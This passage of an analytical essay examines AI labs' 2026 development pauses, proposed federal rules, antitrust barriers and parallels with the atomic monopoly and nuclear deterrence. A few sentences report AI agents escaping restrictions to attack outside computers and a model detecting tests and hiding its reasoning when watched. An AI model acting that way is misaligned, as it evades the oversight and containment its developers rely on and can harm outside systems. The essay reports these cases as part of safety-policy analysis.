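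Restricting or delaying a release does little to slow research inside the company. When Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold the results, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic may therefore have lost more of its lead in products than in research when it held Mythos back.

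### The delays of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI's agents several times got past their restrictions and attacked outside computers. The company responded in August by announcing a two-week pause in training its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until the end of the month.

Pausing did not guarantee that OpenAI would wait for a clear answer about safety. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The researchers testing Astra told OpenAI that they could not determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

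Later in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns about the new model.

Anthropic delayed its next model at an earlier stage. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. He said no particular incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic had also fixed over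 18,000 internal security weaknesses and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers.

The delay was at least six weeks, but smaller experiments continued, so Anthropic did not lose a full six weeks of progress. Shortly before the announcement, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, the company would advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it would have at the old pace, even if all progress stopped for six weeks.

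Outsiders have no good way to check the delay, because Anthropic set the original date and will decide when to resume. Tech Trenches finds one reason to believe it. Anthropic said in its investor prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect it against theft. Anthropic could face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus, so the prospectus is better evidence than the essay. The filing date also means that the delay was not a new concession on 30 November.

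### What Amodei would do alone and what he wants in law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was starting to speed up its own development, and he feared that more capable agents could soon do enormous damage if they behaved as badly as some had that summer. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangerous ones to come. Now that researchers have current models to study, he believes another year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

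Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and needed government support. But in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he urged companies to start setting standards together without waiting for laws.

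Anthropic had started working with evaluators by the time of Dario Amodei's second essay. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that the evaluators have received all the access an employee would have, because AI companies also have trade secrets to protect.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still thought stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The law would make companies assess their models' risks and submit the models for testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. Anthropic has already taken smaller steps by itself on three other matters.

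| Measure | What Anthropic does alone | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Has begun working with them | All frontier companies admit them |
| Using a new model to help build the next | Waits 14 days after training | Companies wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency says so |
| Training more capable models | Has postponed one pretraining run by at least six weeks | The agency can block training or use of a model beyond set thresholds if its safeguards are inadequate |

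The waiting period is meant to prevent AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. If a new model makes research *m* times as fast as the old one did, a company that waits *d* days before using it loses

*d* × (1 − 1/*m*) days.

If a model makes research one and a half times as fast, a 14-day wait delays research by about five days and a 90-day wait delays it by 30. If the model makes research ten times as fast, the delays are about 13 and 81 days. The rule therefore delays research more as models get better at speeding it up. Even if a model could build its successor in a week, a 90-day wait would keep the generations about three months apart, unless the older model could finish the work sooner.

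Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. But the rule exempts work on safety and security, and Anthropic currently decides for itself which work qualifies. Such work is often hard to separate from work on capabilities. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

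OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, to decide where the thresholds lie. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely next words. OpenAI has begun publishing its own figures, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparison difficult. Perplexity may also miss some of what a model learns in later training, when developers reward it for completing tasks rather than predicting text.

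OpenAI says it accepted "a real competitive cost" when it paused in September without knowing whether other laboratories were following similar standards. It now wants shared standards so that the more careful companies do not fall behind. But in its reply it does not propose a law, or say who would enforce the standards or what would happen to a company that ignored them. Amodei, by contrast, wants an agency with the power to block a model.

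OpenAI does call for legislation in a separate blueprint for federal law, where it wrote that democratic processes, not any one company, should determine the pace of AI. The effect of such a law would depend heavily on its details. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that requires a government test before release but does not let the testers block a model. If the testers miss the deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would have force only if the testing agency had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every release.

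### The obstacle of competition law

AI companies cannot replace the missing law with an agreement among themselves without legal risk. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay new models looks much like an agreement to limit supply, which American courts usually condemn without asking why the companies made it.

A concern for safety may not justify limiting competition. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous construction. The court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

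Nobody knows how a court would treat a pause in AI development. An article in Lawfare argues that this uncertainty already discourages laboratories from working together on safety, and that the problem is most severe for a coordinated pause. An earlier Lawfare article discusses safe harbours, which would protect companies from competition lawsuits if their cooperation met certain conditions. The conditions would need to be narrow, because companies allowed to discuss how long to delay a dangerous model could easily move on to discussing prices or which customers each will serve.

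Competition law does not stop a company from slowing down on its own. Nor does it stop companies from obeying a common rule passed by Congress, since that requires no agreement among them. Companies that do want to make an agreement can first ask the Justice Department whether it would object. If they never asked, that would suggest the law was not the main thing keeping them from agreeing.

### What restraint costs

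Most of the evidence about what companies lose by holding back comes from the companies themselves. Amodei says Anthropic gave up much of a lead, and OpenAI says its pause was costly, but neither gives a figure that outsiders can check.

Google's release of Gemini 3 in November 2025 shows how quickly a leading company can come under pressure. *AI Roundup 147* reports that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on important tests and that Google's Gemini app had surged to 650 million monthly users. But Google had already announced that number in October, so the November release cannot have caused the increase. A monthly count also includes people who open the app only once, and it does not show how many of them stopped using ChatGPT. OpenAI had not been holding back for safety. *AI Roundup 147* suggests that the company had been working on too many products at once, so the episode is better evidence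 of what a company loses by falling behind than of what it would lose by pausing.

Sales during Anthropic's delay would be just as hard to interpret. The company released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so customers had new products to buy while it delayed pretraining. If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, the loss will probably not show until the date the postponed model would have gone on sale.

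Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic had warned them in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Yet its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, eleven days after they began trading. Part of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares because the company was joining a group of stock market indexes that day. Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month.

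### Whether leaders write rules to protect themselves

Critics of Amodei's proposals say a leading company has an obvious interest in slowing everyone down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies while established ones could afford to comply. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which would be a huge burden for a start-up but is about 0.25% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it went public. An evaluator may also hesitate to criticise a company that pays it so much.

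David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking "regulatory capture", or shaping its industry's rules for its own benefit. A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October 2026, giving critics further grounds for criticism. UA.News reports that one of the company's lobbyists then promised revisions, including to the provisions on whether federal rules would override state ones.

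Amodei's record is partial evidence against the charge that he wants regulation mainly to protect Anthropic. He asked the Senate for tests and audits of AI models in 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead of Anthropic. In his November essay, he says states should be free to pass stricter laws and companies that obey federal rules should still be liable for harm they cause. A company mainly seeking protection would normally want the opposite. UA.News also reports a different reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who says companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, while the public is watching the AI debate and largely distrusts the industry.

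Whether the proposals would protect the leader depends on the rule. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and every company has to wait 90 days before using a new model in research. If their models speed up research equally, they all lose the same amount of time and Anthropic stays three months ahead. A capability threshold could be worse for the leader, which would reach it first. If the leader needed nine months to show that its model was safe, its rivals would reach the threshold in the meantime. They could then copy its methods, and all the companies might move past the threshold at the same time. Amodei prefers thresholds to limits on computing power, which weakens the charge that he wants to preserve the present order. But a newcomer would still have to pay for evaluators and audits before it could challenge the established companies.

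Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is sincere. He objects to letting the company that is winning decide how fast everyone should go. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution. A law would take the decision away from Amodei, but Trump has refused to slow AI down, so for now Anthropic decides how long its pause should last.

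## Which lessons of the atomic monopoly apply to AI

A lead in AI differs from the atomic monopoly in several ways, and each difference could make some lesson from the 1940s useless. For example, no company could have paused the atomic programme in 1946, because the American government owned all of it.

A lesson from the atomic monopoly applies to AI only if the conditions that produced the outcome still hold. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cites American restraint during the monopoly as a sign that ethics, politics and international norms can stop a state from using all its power. But Truman also had practical reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. He had few bombs at first, and he expected to lose Western Europe in a war. A leader whose AI could disarm a rival with little loss would not have those reasons, so Truman's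 decision is weak evidence that principle alone would restrain such a leader.

The lesson from the failure of atomic secrecy applies better to AI. Hatz describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that Soviet spies got into even the Manhattan Project. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they have a very powerful system, because secrecy would not keep rivals far enough behind. Secrecy failed at Los Alamos because some people who knew the secrets wanted to pass them on, which could happen just as easily at an AI company.

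### What researchers have inferred

Hatz's 2025 review covers 43 works, including Ord's study, that use nuclear history to devise national strategy, design international institutions, regulate safety within a country, and study early attempts to control a new technology. The works on safety regulation are the most optimistic. They recommend practices from the nuclear power industry, such as requiring an operator to show in advance that a risk is below a set limit. This requires a government with authority over the operator, and governments have that authority over AI companies too. It also requires a decent estimate of the risk, which engineers can make much more easily for a reactor than for a new AI model.

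Proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency have drawn more criticism. The agency's inspectors can measure nuclear material, but software is much harder to track and changes faster than institutions do. Baker, in one of the works Hatz reviews, argues more hopefully that if inspectors concentrated on chips, the problem might become no harder than those nuclear inspectors have already solved.

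Hatz's review is a good guide to which lessons are popular, but not to how many are sound. It finds that researchers "often explicitly reflect" on the similarities and differences between nuclear technology and AI, but it does not count how many checked whether the condition their lesson depends on holds.

Hatz also argues that the differences between AI and the bomb matter less than critics suppose. Even if the two are not much alike, researchers can borrow a concept such as deterrence, learn from a failed policy, or cite the Acheson–Lilienthal plan to get a hearing for an equally bold idea. That is true, but predicting how a rival will behave, or how long a control will last, does require similar conditions.

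### How the two leads differ

| | Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Lead in AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the leader has | One kind of weapon | A general technology with civilian and military uses |
| How others learn of success | A test, which leaves fallout | Often only when a company releases a model |
| Scarce input | Uranium | Advanced chips |
| Owner | A government | Several private companies |
| Length of lead | Four years and six weeks | Seven or eight months over China |
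| Source of harm | People who choose to use it | People who choose to use it, or loss of control |
| Main rival's nuclear weapons | None | Hundreds in China, thousands in Russia |

AI has so many uses that governments will find it hard to agree on what to limit. NIPP (2026), an American defence think-tank, criticises official American and Chinese statements of July 2025 for treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap. It thinks the two countries are really competing over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. Chips are harder to limit by treaty than missile launchers, because the same chips can run a translation service one week and help design a weapon the next.

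Progress in AI is also harder to detect than progress toward an atomic bomb. Some American officials refused to believe that the Soviet Union had a bomb even after an aircraft had collected fallout from its first test. Superintelligence is unlikely to produce any comparable sign, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* calls the threshold for AGI "potentially unknowable". A government might therefore think it was still ahead when it was not, or panic about a breakthrough that never happened.

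Chips and uranium are scarce for different reasons. Prospectors can find more uranium, as the Soviets did, but a country that cannot buy advanced chips has to build one of the world's most difficult industries. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, against 15 per cent for China. But a study covered in Hatz's review warns against taking the comparison too far. Chips are not radioactive, so they are easier to hide, and someone who gets hold of a trained model does not need the chips that trained it.

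### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

The largest difference is that America's main rivals now have nuclear weapons. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive a nuclear attack, along with some way of ordering their use, for it to retaliate. A leader in AI would have a decisive strategic advantage over China or Russia only if it could remove their second-strike capability or make it irrelevant.

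In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He imagines sensors that find submarines and mobile missiles, and swarms of tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces from within. Hendrycks and his colleagues compare a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

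Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined him in the interview, are much more doubtful. They say an attacker would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, block the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles launched in response.

Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. Radar is of little use under water, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for small wakes on the surface. The American navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, but those submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Today Russia and China generally keep theirs closer to home, where they can protect them, and either country could confuse a search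 by playing recordings of submarines.

Finding missiles on trucks is a more promising use of AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. A program that used them to narrow down a launcher's location would also reduce the number of warheads needed to bombard the area. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building dummy launchers and driving faster. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help deception more than detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view, in which AI acts as a "fog of war machine" and deterrence still works, with that of Hendrycks and his colleagues.

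An attacker that disabled the rival's command system might not need to find every weapon. But some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, too deep for even a direct nuclear hit to destroy. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to help disable the command system, and also the hardest to assess. IAPS notes that governments can cut such systems off from outside networks. The attacker also could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery. Even a successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have told the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system for ensuring retaliation after the leadership is dead.

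Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. A missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and it can release decoys that cost far less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says that the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

An example with invented numbers shows how demanding a disarming strike is. Suppose a rival has six submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

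0.99¹⁰⁶ ≈ 34 per cent.

To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying every target, the attacker would need to be about 99.95 per cent sure of destroying each one. If one submarine survived and fired 100 warheads, a defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would still have a 63 per cent chance of letting at least one through. Both calculations assume that failures are independent, which they would not be in reality. If the attacker relied on one system to find every target, a single flaw could leave many of them untouched.

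Strategists disagree about whether a country with a technological lead must be able to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons to benefit from it. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent achieves nothing useful, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long been based on the opposite view, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, a country leading in AI could benefit well before it could fully disarm a rival, because its threats to escalate would become more believable. But the rival would have more reason to fire early in a crisis.

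### The argument from cost

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more detailed case that an AI leader could disarm its rivals. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike is physically possible but has so far been too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the engineering and paperwork in weapons development and cut the price of military hardware by a factor of ten.

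The leader could then afford several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites would look for submarine wakes and mobile launchers, and others would use lasers to search up to 200 metres underwater in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow the submarines the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors would wait in orbit for any missiles that survived. Pimpale also thinks very accurate warheads could be much less powerful, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. He expects that to weaken the moral taboo on using nuclear weapons.

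His example of how AI would change the economics of missile defence assumes a larger price cut than he forecasts. In the example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defence has to spend ten times as much as the offence. If AI reduces the interceptor's price to $100,000, the ratio is reversed. That is a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's, and the rival could still make defence cost more than attack by adding cheap decoys.

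Even a tenfold reduction in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two rocket companies that spend between 49 and 69 per cent of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, mostly production, by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale replies that production also includes a lot of engineering. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may be worth only a few thousand. His forecast is therefore possible, but only if similar savings are available on most of what the attacker builds.

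He also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival eight months behind in AI could make many of the same savings eight months later. So the argument holds only if the lead is much longer than the present one or the rival fails to use the AI it has.

### From discovery to fielded forces

Winter-Levy says that the critical question is whether AI gives the leader a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Suppose the leader needs *F* months to field a new capability after discovering how to build it. The rival notices *n* months after the discovery and takes another *R* months to field a countermeasure. The leader then has an advantage for

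*n* + *R* − *F* months,

or no advantage at all if the result is negative.

A satellite network might take 60 months to build. If the rival noticed after 12 months and needed 24 more to build extra launchers and decoys, it would be ready two years before the network was. New software that found launchers in existing satellite images might take only six months to put into service. If the rival again took 36 months to notice and respond, the leader would have an advantage for 30 months. A real rival might take even longer to notice, because improving software doesn't require launches or construction that it could see.

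Fielding a new technology can use up much of a lead, as the slow growth of the American atomic stockpile showed. Unless AI made building and testing far quicker, a lead of seven or eight months would end long before a new satellite network was in orbit. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI could produce a strategic surprise only if armed forces had integrated it into their operations. According to the Modern War Institute's article, general-purpose technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through an economy.

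Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast acceleration of AI research could change their conclusion, but they still expect politics and bureaucracy to slow things down. A president would have to trust that an AI system had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, and then launch hundreds or thousands of warheads in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that nuclear weapons would protect a state without comparable AI only temporarily, because it would be unable to improve its forces quickly enough and would eventually lose its ability to retaliate. This seems plausible if the gap stays wide for many years. But the usual argument for racing is that even a short lead produces a decisive advantage, whereas here the leader would need a lasting lead to gain one.

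### Power without a disarming strike

RAND has introduced the idea of a "decisive economic advantage", an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself and becomes lasting dominance. Such a lead might let a country dominate its rivals without disabling their nuclear weapons. It would make the country very rich, but wealth has been a poor way to coerce states with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but little influence over it on issues it cares about.

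Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that an army run by AGI would not protect its owner from retaliation as long as hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them and a single one can do intolerable damage. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report by Jacob Stokes, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI arrives, which leaves open the possibility that the first to build it ends up no stronger.

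The sceptics have the better case if the lead over China or Russia is a matter of months. If the lead grew to several years and the leader spent that time building hardware, Pimpale's scenario would be much harder to dismiss. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and those without a nuclear-armed ally would have far less protection against a leader in AI.

Frelinger and Mueller warn that the mere expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage could drive a dangerous all-out race. Pimpale, who thinks the advantage may be real, similarly expects that governments that feared for their deterrent would build more warheads and prepare to launch them on warning, long before anyone could carry out a disarming strike.

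### Which lessons survive

| Lesson from the 1940s | Does it apply to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy slows a follower but does not stop it | Yes | Employees can take secrets elsewhere, and a thief can copy a finished model. |
| A leader can badly misjudge how soon a rival will catch up | Yes | A determined government can still hide its best work and take resources from other uses. |
| A follower that expects to catch up will resist vague threats | Yes | China has the same reason to wait that Stalin had, and it has nuclear weapons as well. |
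| A rival will refuse a deal that preserves the leader's advantage until the end | Yes | The rival would still be giving up its chance to catch up before it got much in return. |
| The leader will soon know when a rival has caught up | No | A new model leaves no fallout, and its developer does not have to release it. |
| The follower cannot attack the source of the leader's advantage | No | China could reach American data centres with cyberattacks or missiles. |
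| One government decides how to use the lead | No | Several companies own the technology, and each can lose its lead to the others. |
| An international authority could own all the dangerous plants | No | The chips that could train a dangerous model also run ordinary commercial services. |
| Control of a scarce material delays a rival by only a few years | It depends on how soon China can make advanced chips in quantity | The Soviets needed to find more uranium, while China needs to build an industry. |
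| A leader's restraint would not slow the follower | It depends on how much Chinese laboratories rely on American models | Stalin's scientists could continue with what they already had, but a laboratory that copies needs something new to copy. |
| The lead will end before it becomes decisive | It depends on whether AI can produce usable forces faster than rivals can adapt | The United States spent most of its monopoly building up a small stockpile. |

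None of these lessons shows how to keep control of the technology itself, a problem that Truman never had with the bomb.
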